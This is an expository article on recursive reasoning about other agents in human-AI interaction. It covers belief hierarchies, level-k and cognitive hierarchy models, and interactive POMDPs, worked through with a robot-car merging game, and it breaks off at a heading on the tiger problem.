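# Recursive reasoning about other agents in human-AI interaction and planning

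## Reasoning about what others believe about you

Recursive reasoning is reasoning about agents who are themselves reasoning, sometimes about the reasoner. A seller does this when she considers what the buyer thinks her lowest price is. Game theorists, psychologists and AI researchers all study it, mostly with their own models and vocabulary. It matters for AI systems that act among people, as in traffic, bargaining or shared work, because people form expectations about these systems and act on them. A system that models those expectations may coordinate better with people, but it may also be able to exploit them.

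### A merging game

A robot car reaches the end of an on-ramp beside a car with a human driver. The robot can merge or wait. The driver can yield, which opens a gap, or hold her speed. Each chooses before seeing what the other does. The first number in each cell below is the robot's payoff, and the second is the driver's.

| | Driver yields | Driver holds |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot merges** | 4, 1 | -20, -20 |
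| **Robot waits** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

If the robot merges and the driver holds her speed, they collide. If the robot waits and the driver holds her speed, she passes and the robot merges behind her. If the robot waits and the driver yields, both have slowed down unnecessarily.

Let *p* be the robot's estimate of the probability that the driver will yield. Merging is worth 4*p* - 20(1 - *p*), or 24*p* - 20, to the robot, and waiting is worth 1 - *p*. Merging is better only when *p* is above 21/25, or 0.84. Let *q* be the driver's estimate of the probability that the robot will merge. Yielding is worth *q* to her, and holding is worth 3(1 - *q*) - 20*q*, or 3 - 23*q*. Yielding is better for her when *q* is above 3/24, or 0.125. The thresholds are far apart because the robot loses 21 points by merging when the driver holds and gains only 4 by merging when she yields, while the driver loses only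 3 points by yielding when the robot waits and gains 21 by yielding when it merges.

The robot's best move depends on what the driver believes about it, because her choice depends on *q*, the probability she assigns to its merging. If the robot can count on her to take whichever action is better for her, then *p* is the probability that her *q* exceeds 0.125. So the robot should merge when it is more than 84% sure that she thinks the chance of its merging is more than one in eight.

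### The terms

A belief here is an assignment of probabilities, whether a person holds it or a planning program computes it. An agent's best response is the action with the highest expected payoff, given what it believes the others will do. A first-order belief is about another agent's goals, knowledge or next action, and *p* and *q* are both first-order beliefs. A second-order belief, such as the robot's estimate of *q*, is about what another agent believes, including what that agent believes about the agent holding the belief. Depth of reasoning is the number of times an agent nests one agent's reasoning inside another's.

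The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) formally defines beliefs about what others believe. For two players, a first-order belief is a probability distribution over the other player's actions. A second-order belief is a distribution over pairs, each consisting of an action the other player might take and a first-order belief that player might hold. A robot needs these pairs to judge how likely a driver is to yield while expecting the robot to merge, which is sensible, or to yield while certain that the robot will wait, which is not. Separate estimates of the driver's action and belief would not give the robot those probabilities.

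Agents typically revise their beliefs on new evidence by conditioning (Bayes' rule). Suppose the robot starts with *p*, the probability that the driver will yield, at 0.6 and then sees the driver lift off the accelerator. If 80% of drivers who are going to yield do this, and 10% of those who aren't, the new value of *p* is 0.48/(0.48 + 0.04), or about 0.92. This changes the robot's best action from waiting to merging.

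The encyclopedia defines a player as rational when her action is a best response to her *first-order* belief. The robot therefore needs only *p*, its first-order belief about the driver, to choose its move. Working out what the driver thinks of the robot is useful if it improves *p* or shows how the robot could change *p* by changing her mind.

### The regress and three ways to end it

The driver also has to estimate her *q*. If she assumes the robot plans competently, she expects it to merge when its *p* is above 0.84, so her *q* is the probability she assigns to its *p* being that high. But the robot's *p* depends on its estimate of *q*, so she has to estimate that estimate, the robot has to estimate hers, and so on. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, called this an "infinite regress in reciprocal expectations" and blamed it for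 the slow progress of the theory of games whose players do not know each other's payoffs. The number of beliefs also grows with the number of players. A player facing four others has to form four first-order expectations and then sixteen second-order ones.

A **Nash equilibrium** is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. It stops the regress by assuming that each side correctly expects what the other will do, so further nesting changes nothing. The merging game has two equilibria without randomising: the robot merges and the driver yields, or the robot waits and the driver holds. In a third, the driver yields with probability 0.84 and the robot merges with probability 0.125, which leaves each indifferent between its two actions. This third equilibrium is worse for both than either of the first two, and it produces a collision 2% of the time.

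Because there are three equilibria, the robot cannot tell from the theory which to expect. More reasoning does not settle the matter either. Suppose all players are rational, all believe this of each other, all believe that the others believe it, and so on without end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it follows only that nobody plays an action that would be removed by successive rounds of eliminating strictly dominated actions. An action is strictly dominated if some alternative does better whatever the others do. No action in the merging game is strictly dominated, so all four outcomes remain possible, including the collision. In that outcome, the robot merges because it falsely expects her to yield, and she holds because she falsely expects it to wait, so each makes a best response to a false belief.

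**A complete hierarchy of beliefs.** Harsanyi kept the whole infinite sequence of beliefs about beliefs but wrote it compactly. Each player has a type, which sums up that player's payoffs and beliefs. A lottery whose odds all the players know assigns everyone's type, and each player then learns only their own. Suppose robots are either bold or cautious, drivers are either wary or confident, and a hundred meetings between them divide as follows.

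| Meetings per hundred | Wary driver | Confident driver |
|---|---|---|
| **Bold robot** | 18 | 2 |
| **Cautious robot** | 48 | 32 |

A bold robot knows that 18 of its 20 meetings are with wary drivers. If wary drivers yield and confident ones hold, its *p* is 0.9 and it merges. A cautious robot's *p* is 48/80, or 0.6, so it waits. A wary driver meets a bold robot in 18 of 66 cases, so her *q* is about 0.27 and she yields. A confident driver's *q* is 2/34, or about 0.06, so he holds. Every type is making a best response, and the beliefs of every order follow from the same four numbers. For example, a bold robot is 90% sure that it faces a driver who thinks there is a 27% chance that it is bold. Two meetings in a hundred still end in a crash, because a bold robot merges while a confident driver holds.

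Real drivers don't know any such table, and the assumption that they all share one is an obvious weakness. Harsanyi later extended the theory to players whose probabilities do not come from a common lottery. Another question is whether types can express every possible hierarchy of beliefs. Mertens and Zamir (1985), in *Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information*, settled this for probabilistic beliefs. They built the hierarchies one level at a time and kept only the coherent ones, in which players' higher-order beliefs agree with their lower-order ones and players are certain of their own beliefs. In the limit they obtained a space in which a type is a probability distribution over the facts of the situation and everyone else's types. This definition is circular, but they proved that such a space exists. Siniscalchi (2007), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, credits Armbruster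 and Böge, and Böge and Eisele, with similar constructions.

The full space is impractical as a guide to building anything. *Data as Commodity* (2025), which uses it to work out what information is worth, calls it the correct general answer but "useless for computation", since the second level already consists of probability distributions over a continuum. However, Mertens and Zamir proved that a model with finitely many states can approximate any self-contained part of the space as closely as one likes. Hand-built tables like the one above are therefore reasonable approximations if the right types are chosen.

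The remaining option is to stop the recursion at a finite depth. In the formal model in *Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty* (Kets, 2021), a player of depth 2 has beliefs about the facts and about the other player's beliefs about the facts, but none beyond that. Such a player cannot distinguish between opponents who differ only at higher orders. For example, a depth-2 robot could represent a driver who expects it to merge, but it could not distinguish a driver who expects this because she thinks the robot is counting on her to yield from one who thinks the robot has not noticed her.

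Most models used in practice limit recursive reasoning to a fixed depth. Level-k models start with an agent that does not reason about others, and each higher level best-responds to the one below, up to a fixed number of levels. Interactive POMDPs, which include models of other agents in a planner's model of the world, usually stop at a set depth too. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) points out a drawback, which is that the modeller has to specify the bottom-level strategies in advance. Kets adds that other models of bounded reasoning require players to believe their opponents are less sophisticated than themselves, a restriction that her own framework avoids.

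An agent that limits its recursion must choose where to stop, and deeper is not always better. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes two cars approaching each other on a narrow road. Each driver reasons one step about the other, assuming the other does not reason at all, so both swerve to the same side and crash. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) treats choosing a depth as a separate task from reasoning correctly at that depth. According to the paper, an agent that stays too shallow can miss another's malice, and one that goes too deep in a cooperative task can come to suspect harm where there is none.

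### Predicting actions, inferring minds, and modelling beliefs about oneself

An AI can interact well with people without reasoning about their minds. Suppose a fleet of robot cars has logged a thousand merges at one ramp, and drivers yielded in nine hundred of them. That record alone puts *p*, the probability that a driver yields, at 0.9 and justifies merging. The software predicts drivers' behaviour from past behaviour, without modelling what any driver wants or thinks.

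A more ambitious system infers the goals and beliefs behind the behaviour, an ability psychologists call theory of mind (ToM). It might work out from a driver's speed that she is in a hurry, or from the angle of her head that she has not seen the ramp. In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) distinguishes this from pattern recognition, which can forecast what people do but cannot give their reasons. He argues that knowing the reasons should help most in rare situations, where there is little past data. He concedes that this remains an open question, since a system must presumably learn about reasons from the same observations.

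Modelling what people believe about the AI itself is a further step, and a system can take the previous step without it. Suppose local drivers discover that the robot cars always brake when challenged. Their *q* drops below 0.125 and they stop yielding, while the logged rate is still 90%. Software that only counts how often drivers yield will discover the change through bad encounters. Software that tracks *q* could anticipate it if its account of how drivers form their expectations is right, but if that account is wrong, the plain count may well do better. Cuzzolin cites researchers who hold that theory of mind between humans and AI requires at least second-order models. The merging game supports the weaker claim that such models are worth having when people's expectations of the machine are changing, or when the machine's own conduct changes them.

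Success alone does not show which of these abilities a system is using. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) had language models play repeated hide-and-seek against programmed opponents. A model could score well just by exploiting how often its opponent picked each action. Because the opponents were programs, what they expected the model to do next could be looked up. The study could therefore grade the models separately on their winnings, their forecasts of the opponent's move, and their reports of the opponent's belief about them.

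### How different fields number the levels

Researchers count depth of reasoning from different starting points, so the same number can describe different agents. In the level-k tradition, a level-0 agent does not reason about others; in the version in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013), it picks among its actions uniformly at random. Xie and colleagues' ToM0 opponents learn the other player's tendencies from the record of play and respond to them. Mu and colleagues use ToM-0 for an agent that treats its partner as part of the environment and chooses what looks best on that basis. Wagner and colleagues start their depth of mentalising (DoM) scale at -1, for an agent that considers only its own policy.

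| What the agent models | Highest order of belief | Level-k | ToM in Xie and colleagues | ToM in Mu and colleagues | DoM in Wagner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the other as an agent | None | 0 | No equivalent | 0 | -1 |
| The other's actions | First | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The other as someone predicting its actions | Second | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| The other as someone who models it as a predictor | Third | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

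Each row matches agents by their level of nesting, but agents in the same row can still behave differently. A level-1 robot that assumes drivers choose at random has a fixed *p* of 0.5, so it waits at the ramp however many drivers have made room for it. A ToM0 robot starts merging once its running estimate passes 0.84. The two behave more alike if level 0 is fitted to data. In *LSTM model predicting outcome of strategic thinking task exhibits representations of level-k* (2023), players estimate level-0 play from the recent history of the game, which makes level 1 look much like a ToM0 learner.

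The definition of "level 0" can vary even within a single study. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) uses a level-0 opponent that plays at random when a language model has to infer its habits from a list of past moves, but plays one fixed action when the model reads a description of it. According to the paper, accuracy against the two is not comparable. The same caution applies to scores from different laboratories, unless their level-0 agents behave alike.

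## Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models of limited depth

A level-k agent stops the regress by assuming that everyone else reasons exactly one step less than it does. The modeller supplies the level-0 anchor, written a(0), which may be a single action or a random choice among several. The higher levels follow from it:

a(k) = BR(a(k-1)), for k = 1, 2, 3, ...

Here BR(a) is the best response to others who play a. A level-2 player expects the others to play a(1), because she thinks they expect a(0). All her beliefs about beliefs follow from her level and the anchor.

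### Guessing two-thirds of the average

The standard example is a guessing game. Players each choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Economists call it a beauty contest, after Keynes, who compared investing to a newspaper competition in which readers win by picking the faces that most other readers pick.

If level-0 players choose at random, their average is 50. A level-1 player expects that average and guesses 2/3 × 50, or 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone to guess 33.3, so she guesses 22.2, and a level-3 player guesses 14.8. Each further level multiplies the guess by two-thirds, so the guesses fall towards zero, which is the Nash equilibrium.

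The level-3 player's belief is odd. To work out her guess she had to imagine people who choose at random and people who stop after one step, yet she assumes that she will meet neither. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, proposed that each player instead expects a mixture of all the lower levels. In their model the share of the population at level k follows a Poisson distribution:

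f(k) = e^(-τ) τ^k / k!

The single parameter τ (tau) is the average number of steps. A level-k player knows the relative sizes of the groups below her but overlooks anyone who thinks as far as she does or further. She therefore believes that the share of players at level h is

g(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + ... + f(k-1)], for h below k.

Camerer and colleagues chose the Poisson distribution because they expected each extra step of reasoning to strain working memory, so that f(k)/f(k-1), the ratio of players who reason k steps to those who reason k-1, shrinks as k grows. In a Poisson distribution that ratio is τ/k, where τ is the mean number of steps. In four of the five data sets they checked, the Poisson model fitted almost as well as a model that estimated the share of players at each level up to 7 separately.

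Suppose τ is 1.5. Levels 0, 1 and 2 then make up 22.3%, 33.5% and 25.1% of the population, a ratio of 1 to 1.5 to 1.125. A level-1 player expects all the others to be at level 0 and guesses 33.3, as before. A level-2 player expects 40% of the others to average 50 and 60% to guess 33.3. She therefore expects an overall average of 40 and guesses two-thirds of that, or 26.7. A level-3 player expects 27.6% of the others to be at level 0, 41.4% at level 1 and 31.0% at level 2. Her expected average is 13.8 + 13.8 + 8.3, or 35.9, so she guesses 23.9.

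| Level | Share of population (τ = 1.5) | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

The two models diverge because a level-k player assumes everyone else is exactly one level below her, while a cognitive hierarchy player at a high level still accounts for random and one-step players. As k grows, the cognitive hierarchy player's beliefs approach the true make-up of the population. Her guess settles just above 22, which wins because it is two-thirds of that population's average guess. A level-k player's guess moves away from that number as k rises above 2.

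The difference is larger in the previous section's merging game, where the robot should merge if the driver's probability of yielding is above 0.84, and the driver should yield if the robot's probability of merging is above 0.125. We assume that the level-0 robot and the level-0 driver both choose at random.

| Level | Robot, level-k | Driver, level-k | Robot, cognitive hierarchy | Driver, cognitive hierarchy |
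|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Waits | Yields | Waits | Yields |
| 2 | Merges | Holds | Waits | Yields |
| 3 | Waits | Yields | Merges | Yields |
| 4 | Merges | Holds | Merges | Yields |

Under level-k, behaviour flips from each level to the next, and a level-2 robot that meets a level-2 driver crashes into her. With τ at 1.5, the cognitive hierarchy settles on one of the two good equilibria from level 3 onwards. The margin is thin, as a level-2 robot estimates the chance that the driver yields at 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6, or 0.8, and a level-3 robot estimates it at 0.86. Camerer and colleagues found the same flipping in a game where firms simultaneously decide whether to enter a market of limited size. Level-k players alternate by level between entering only small markets and entering only large ones, whereas in experiments entry rises fairly smoothly with market size.

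### Allowing for mistakes

Both models have players above level 0 choose the best response every time, so a single slip would refute them. Analysts usually add quantal response, under which a player chooses better actions more often but not always. The probability of choosing action s is

P(s) = exp(λ u(s)) / Σ exp(λ u(s')),

where u(s) is the expected payoff of s given the player's beliefs, the sum runs over all available actions, and λ (lambda) measures precision. At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows it approaches the best response. A level-1 robot in the merging game expects -8 from merging and 0.5 from waiting. With λ at 0.1 it still merges 30% of the time, and with λ at 0.5 it merges 1.4% of the time. Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones, which is the main attraction of the formula over a fixed error rate.

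Noise can also replace limited depth altogether. In a quantal response equilibrium, players make mistakes but predict one another's mistakes correctly. In a cognitive hierarchy model, players instead choose the best response to incorrect predictions of what others will do.

### The founding experiments

Stahl and Wilson (1994) had people play ten games with three actions for each player. According to *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication* (Georganas, Healy and Weber, 2015), about a quarter of the players were at level 1, half were at level 2, a quarter played the Nash equilibrium and almost nobody was at level 0. Stahl and Wilson's level-2 players responded to a noisy version of level 1, which works much like a mixture of levels 0 and 1, so their model combined features of the level-k and cognitive hierarchy models.

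Nagel ran the guessing game in the laboratory for *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995). Camerer and colleagues list 66 German students who played the two-thirds version in groups of 14 to 16, with an average guess of 37.2. Hahn, Goswami and Mela (2014) report in *A Bayesian hierarchical model for inferring player strategy types* that guesses in this and other early studies bunched near 50p, 50p² and 50p³, where p is the fraction of the average that wins. When p is two-thirds, those are the guesses of levels 1, 2 and 3. Nagel had already reported in *Experimental Results on Interactive Competitive Guessing* that a group's guesses move towards the equilibrium when it plays again and sees the results. The models therefore describe first encounters, before people have had a chance to learn.

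Camerer and colleagues estimated τ in 24 sets of guessing-game data and found a median of 1.61. It was 1.0 for a group of chief executives, 1.1 for a group of 80-year-olds, 1.6 for American high-school students, 2.8 for portfolio managers and 3.7 for game theorists. They chose each τ to match the average guess, so that match is not evidence for the model. The spread of guesses is a better test, and the predicted and actual standard deviations had a correlation of 0.72. In other kinds of games, 60 estimates had a median of 1.55, and half of them lay between 0.98 and 2.21. The model also fitted these games better than Nash equilibrium did. One or two steps of reasoning is a reasonable first guess for strangers in a new game, though some groups lie well outside that range.

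A cluster of guesses near 33 could have many causes, so Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006) designed 16 two-person games in which the levels are easier to tell apart. In one game, a player may guess from 100 to 500 and aims for 0.7 times her opponent's guess, while her opponent may guess from 300 to 900 and aims for 1.3 times hers. If level-0 players guess the midpoint of their range on average, a level-1 player in her position guesses 0.7 × 600, or 420. A level-2 player in her position expects him to guess 1.3 × 300, or 390, and so guesses 0.7 × 390, or 273. Few people would guess 273 without doing that calculation. Georganas and colleagues found that 48.9% of the guesses in the comparable parts of that experiment exactly matched level 1, 2, 3 or equilibrium. Even so, Costa-Gomes and Crawford left 33 of their 88 subjects unclassified.

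*The 11-20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) studies a game with easier arithmetic. Two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they request. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Requesting 20 is the obvious choice for someone who ignores the other player, so level 1 requests 19, level 2 requests 18 and level 3 requests 17. Almost all subjects reasoned no further than level 3. Each further step only requires subtracting one, so they probably did not stop because the arithmetic was hard.

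### Watching the steps

People could choose a level-2 action without thinking through levels 0 and 1. *A Window of Cognition* (Chen, Huang and Wang, 2017) looked for these intermediate steps by tracking the eyes of 17 Caltech students as they played 24 two-person games on a grid. Each player chose a square, aiming for a set distance and direction from the other's choice. Suppose player A wants to be two squares to the left of player B, and B wants to be two squares below A. If level 0 picks the centre, a level-2 A should look at the centre, then two squares below it, where a level-1 B would go, and then two squares to the left of that.

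Chen and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the order and duration of each student's looks. It placed one student at level 0, six at level 1, four at level 2, four at level 3 and two at equilibrium. They then classified the students again from their final choices alone, and the two methods agreed for ten of the 17. If the methods were unrelated but produced similar proportions, they would agree for about four. This is good evidence that some people carry out the steps in order. However, the sample is small, and the display lit up whichever square a student looked at, which encouraged counting on the grid.

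The students' first looks fell mostly on the centre, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign of where reasoning starts. But the students had to stare at the centre of the screen before each game to recalibrate the eye tracker, which may account for some of those looks.

Asking people what they expect of others gives a more direct test of the cognitive hierarchy. In *Testing Cognitive Hierarchy Assumptions* (Fragiadakis, Kovaliukaite and Rojo Arjona, 2017), 81 people forecast how 20 others had played games similar to the 11-20 game. In one game, players chose a number from 1 to 14 and earned a large bonus for being exactly three below their opponent, so levels 0 to 4 choose 14, 11, 8, 5 and 2. Forecasters distributed 20 boxes over the numbers and earned more when their boxes matched the real choices more closely. A strict level-k thinker should put all the boxes on one number, but 48% of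 the forecasters who expected some players at a given level also expected players at every level below it. They also tended to add boxes in order, each on the same level as the last or one level higher.

### The choice of level 0

The analyst picks the anchor, and both the level assigned to a player and the model's predictions depend on that choice. Someone who guesses 22 in the two-thirds game is at level 2 if she starts from 50, but at level 1 if she thinks that an unthinking crowd would average 33. In the merging game, if the level-0 robot always waits instead of choosing at random, level-1 drivers hold their speed rather than yield. Georganas and colleagues note that an analyst free to choose any anchor can fit the data perfectly by setting it equal to the distribution of choices people actually made.

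One reply is to use games in which the plausible anchors have the same best response. In the 11-20 game, 19 is the best response both to a request of 20 and to a random request. Against a random request, 19 earns 21 on average (19 plus a one-in-ten chance of 20 more), while 18 and 20 each earn 20. Arad and Rubinstein give this shared best response as a reason for using the game in an early abstract of their study. Another reply is to fix a rule for level 0 before seeing any data. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar treat every bonus that depends on other players as already won and let level 0 maximise what remains. This gives a request of 20 in the 11-20 game and a bid of zero in an auction where losers also pay their bids.

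Both replies work in the laboratory, where the experimenter designs the payoffs, but only data on drivers can establish what a driver on a ramp expects a level-0 robot to do.

Hahn and colleagues took the objection further by letting every player have a private anchor and private beliefs about the mix of lower levels. For any anchor and beliefs, a player who reasons in steps should guess zero when the winning number is zero times the average, and her guesses should rise increasingly steeply as the fraction increases. They had online workers play with six fractions from 0.3 to 1, without feedback, for a $50 prize in each game. Only about 25% of the players were compatible with any version of the model. Online workers on a base fee of 25 cents may not have thought very hard, but this is still far fewer than one would expect from the bunching of guesses in the early experiments.

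### Levels that change from game to game

If people kept the same level across settings, an AI could learn a person's level in one setting and use it in another, rather than learning it again each time. Georganas and colleagues tested whether levels stay the same by having 116 students at Ohio State University play two kinds of games. Each student played four "undercutting" games, in which the aim is usually to pick the number just below the opponent's, and six of Costa-Gomes and Crawford's guessing games. The table gives the chance that a student showed the same level in two different games, along with the chance if levels were drawn at random.

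| Games compared | Same level | Expected if random |
|---|---|---|
| Two undercutting games | 57.6% | 26.3% |
| Two guessing games | 34.7% | 31.1% |
| Undercutting and guessing games, each pooled | 27.3% | 29.4% |

A student's level in the undercutting games did not predict her level in the guessing games. Of two students, the one who reasoned more deeply in the undercutting games was slightly more likely than not to show the lower level in the guessing games. Tests of IQ and memory did not predict levels in either family of games.

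In the undercutting games and many of the data sets that Camerer and colleagues fitted, a population's average depth is steadier than any one person's, so defenders can answer that the model describes populations. But in the guessing games, the share of students at level 0 ranged from under 1% in one game to 43% in another.

Another answer is that the experimenters prepared their subjects differently. Costa-Gomes and Crawford's subjects read 19 screens of instructions and had to calculate best responses, both their own and their opponent's, before they could start. Georganas and colleagues gave shorter instructions and no such test, and only 14% of the guesses exactly matched a level or the equilibrium. The researchers had to classify the other 86% with a quantal response formula, which tends to label even random guesses as level 1. They conclude that reasoning in steps is one of several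 rules of thumb, and that only some settings prompt it. On that view, a planner should estimate people's levels from the same kind of encounter where it will use the estimates.

### Stakes and opponents

A model with fixed levels also can't account for people thinking harder when more is at stake. In *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, Alaoui and Penta (2014) had 120 students in Barcelona play a version of the 11-20 game in which a tie earned each player 10 extra tokens. They then raised the bonus for requesting exactly one token less than the opponent from 20 tokens to 80. The best response to each number stayed the same, so a player with a fixed level should not have changed her request. The average request fell in every comparison, for example from 16.9 to 15.6 among humanities students and low scorers on a logic test when they played opponents of the same type.

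The opponent's identity mattered less. Science students and high scorers asked for 17.3 on average against their own group and 17.7 against the other group, which suggests they expected shallower reasoning from the other group. The difference was only weakly significant, and it disappeared with the larger bonus. The other group did not adjust to its opponents.

Alaoui and Penta keep the chain of best responses but let the player decide how far to follow it. She takes another step as long as its value, which depends on the payoffs, is at least as great as its mental cost. This sets her depth of reasoning, which may exceed the level at which she plays. For example, a player who can reason four steps but thinks her opponent stops after one will play as level 2. The analyst must specify costs and values that nobody observes directly, but the model still makes testable predictions about the direction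 of effects, such as that larger bonuses never lead to higher requests.

The bonus result is easier to reconcile with the cognitive hierarchy model. With τ at 1.5, a level-2 player expects 40% of opponents to request 20 and 60% to request 19. If the bonus is 20, requesting 19 is worth 19 + 8 + 6 = 33 tokens and requesting 18 is worth 18 + 12 = 30. If the bonus is 80, requesting 19 is worth 57 and requesting 18 is worth 66. She switches from 19 to 18 without reasoning any more deeply, because the larger bonus makes it worthwhile to target the bigger group. This could explain some of the shift in Barcelona.

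### Different levels, same action

A player's choices may not reveal her level even if she reasons exactly as the model assumes. Suppose two players divide ten items. Each names how many she wants, and both get nothing if the claims add up to more than ten. The best response to any claim is to claim everything that is left. If level 0 claims six, level 1 claims four and level 2 claims six again, so an observer can't tell level 2 from level 0. Zhang and Sarkar show that this happens for every anchor in a one-shot version of an item-division game that other researchers had used to measure depth in language models. The merging game has the same problem, since levels 1 and 3 act alike in the level-k columns above.

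They define a game as distinguishable up to depth K if no two levels within that depth choose the same action:

a(i) ≠ a(j) whenever 0 ≤ i < j ≤ K.

Any game with finitely many actions must eventually repeat one, so K is always limited. To make it large, they built the Ring 11-20 game. Five players sit in a circle, and each chooses a number from 1 to 20 and earns that many points. A player earns 10 more for being exactly three below her left neighbour and 3 more for being exactly seven above her right neighbour. Starting from a level-0 choice of 20, the levels choose

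20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13,

and level 10 returns to 20. The game therefore separates levels 0 to 9. The jump from 11 to 18 comes from the second bonus. Against neighbours who choose 11, undercutting with 8 earns 18 points and choosing 20 earns 20, but 18 earns 21. The jumps also expose players who notice that the first few answers fall by three and simply keep subtracting, because they would choose 8 at level 4. Zhang and Sarkar used the game on language models, most of which usually found the right number when told their opponents' level.

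Distinct actions identify a player's level only if she starts from the expected anchor and makes no mistakes. Someone who picks 13 at random in the ring game looks like a level-9 reasoner. Time pressure can have a similar effect. In *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11-20 money request game*, Lindner and Sutter found that players under time pressure came closer to equilibrium play. They suggest that hurried players rely on intuition and feel less drawn to the high numbers, so a lower request need not come from more steps of thought.

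## Interactive POMDPs and beliefs about beliefs

Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models describe a choice that players make once, knowing the rules and the payoffs. A robot on an on-ramp makes many small choices over several seconds, cannot see everything that matters, and learns about the driver as it goes. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) proposed the interactive POMDP (I-POMDP) for situations like this. It extends the POMDP, an established model of planning by a single agent, by adding the other agents and their beliefs to what the planner is uncertain about.

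### Planning alone

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) describes an agent that acts step by step in a world it cannot fully see. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a set of observations and three functions. The transition function T gives the probability of each next state after an action, the observation function O gives the probability of each observation in the new state, and the reward function R gives the payoff. Since the agent doesn't know the state, it keeps a belief b, which assigns a probability to every state. After taking action a and observing o, it works out where the action has probably left the world, then reweights each state by how well that state explains the observation:

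b'(s') = β O(o | s', a) Σ T(s' | s, a) b(s)

The sum runs over the old states s, and β scales the results so they add up to 1. The belief contains everything useful from the agent's history, so a plan needs only to map beliefs to actions.

The usual example is the tiger problem. An agent faces two doors, one hiding a prize and the other a tiger. Opening the door with the prize gives a reward of 10, and opening the door with the tiger gives -100. The agent can instead listen, which gives -1 and lets it hear a growl from the correct side 85% of the time. If it starts at 50-50 and hears a growl on the left, its belief that the tiger is on the left becomes 0.85. With one move remaining, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 110*p* - 100, where *p* is the probability that the tiger is on the left. This is better than the -1 from listening only when *p* is above 0.9.

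Now suppose a second player faces the same doors, and the tiger moves to a random side whenever either player opens one. A POMDP agent can treat the other player as noise, for example by assuming that it opens each door 10% of the time and listens 80% of the time. The agent then gives older growls less weight, because the tiger may have moved since. But these percentages stay the same however the other player behaves, so the agent learns nothing about it.

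### Putting the other agent into the state

An I-POMDP for agent i replaces the state with an interactive state, which pairs the physical state s with a model of the other agent, j. Agent i's belief is a probability distribution over these pairs, so it can represent links between the physical state and the model of j, such as "if the tiger is on the left, j probably knows it".

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi allow two kinds of model. A subintentional model predicts j's actions without giving j beliefs or goals. It might give every action equal probability, or use fixed probabilities estimated from j's past actions, as the fleet of robot cars did with its log of merges. An intentional model consists of a belief and a "frame", which lists j's possible actions and observations, its T, O and R, and how it values future rewards. Agent i assumes that an intentional j takes the best action given its belief.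 An intentional model is therefore a type in Harsanyi's sense that also specifies j's planning problem.

Two assumptions of interactive POMDPs are that agent i cannot observe j's model directly and that i's actions cannot change it directly. Agent i can therefore change j's beliefs only by changing something that j will observe. For example, a robot car can lead a driver to expect it to merge by edging towards her lane where she will see it.

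If j's belief covers models of i, and those models contain beliefs about j, the regress returns. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi cut it off by building the models from the bottom up:

- A level-0 agent has beliefs about the physical state only and treats other agents as noise. It is an ordinary POMDP planner.
- A level-1 agent has beliefs about the physical state and about level-0 and subintentional models of the other agent.
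- A level-l agent has beliefs about the physical state and about models of the other agent at every level up to l-1.

A level-2 agent can be unsure whether it faces a level-1 planner, a level-0 planner or something simpler. This resembles the cognitive hierarchy model, except that the agent updates the probability of each type as it watches the other agent play. Levels are numbered one lower than in level-k models because a level-0 planner already best-responds to noise.

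At the on-ramp, a level-1 robot can represent a driver who hasn't seen the ramp. It can also consider several kinds of driver who differ in *q*, the probability they assign to the robot merging. But those drivers treat the robot as noise, so none would revise *q* by working out what the robot is thinking. The robot must be level 2 to represent a driver who does that.

### Updating a belief about a belief

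Suppose i has taken action a_i and observed o_i. Write θ_j for an intentional model of j, made up of a belief b_j and a frame, and mark new values with a prime. The new belief is

b_i'(s', θ_j') = β Σ b_i(s, θ_j) Σ Pr(a_j | θ_j) T_i(s' | s, a_i, a_j) O_i(o_i | s', a_i, a_j) Σ O_j(o_j | s', a_i, a_j) τ(b_j, a_j, o_j, b_j')

The first sum runs over the old interactive states in which j has the same frame as in θ_j', the second over j's possible actions and the third over j's possible observations. The term τ is 1 if j would move from belief b_j to b_j' after doing a_j and observing o_j, and 0 otherwise. The calculation has five steps:

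1. Predict j's action. Agent i solves j's planning problem from belief b_j. Pr(a_j | θ_j) divides the probability equally among j's best actions and gives the rest zero.
2. Update the physical state. T_i gives the probability of each new state after the two actions together.
3. Simulate what j observed. Agent i can't see j's observation, so it considers every possibility and weights each by O_j.
4. Update j's belief inside i's own. For each observation, i works out what j would now believe. If j is itself modelled at level 1 or higher, this step runs the whole procedure again for j's belief about i, and so on down to level 0.
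5. Weight by i's own observation. O_i favours the interactive states that make o_i likely, and β rescales the result.

Everything except steps 1, 3 and 4 is the ordinary POMDP update. Those three steps also take the most computation, because each model of j is a planning problem that i has to solve before it can predict j's actions.

### One update in the tiger problem

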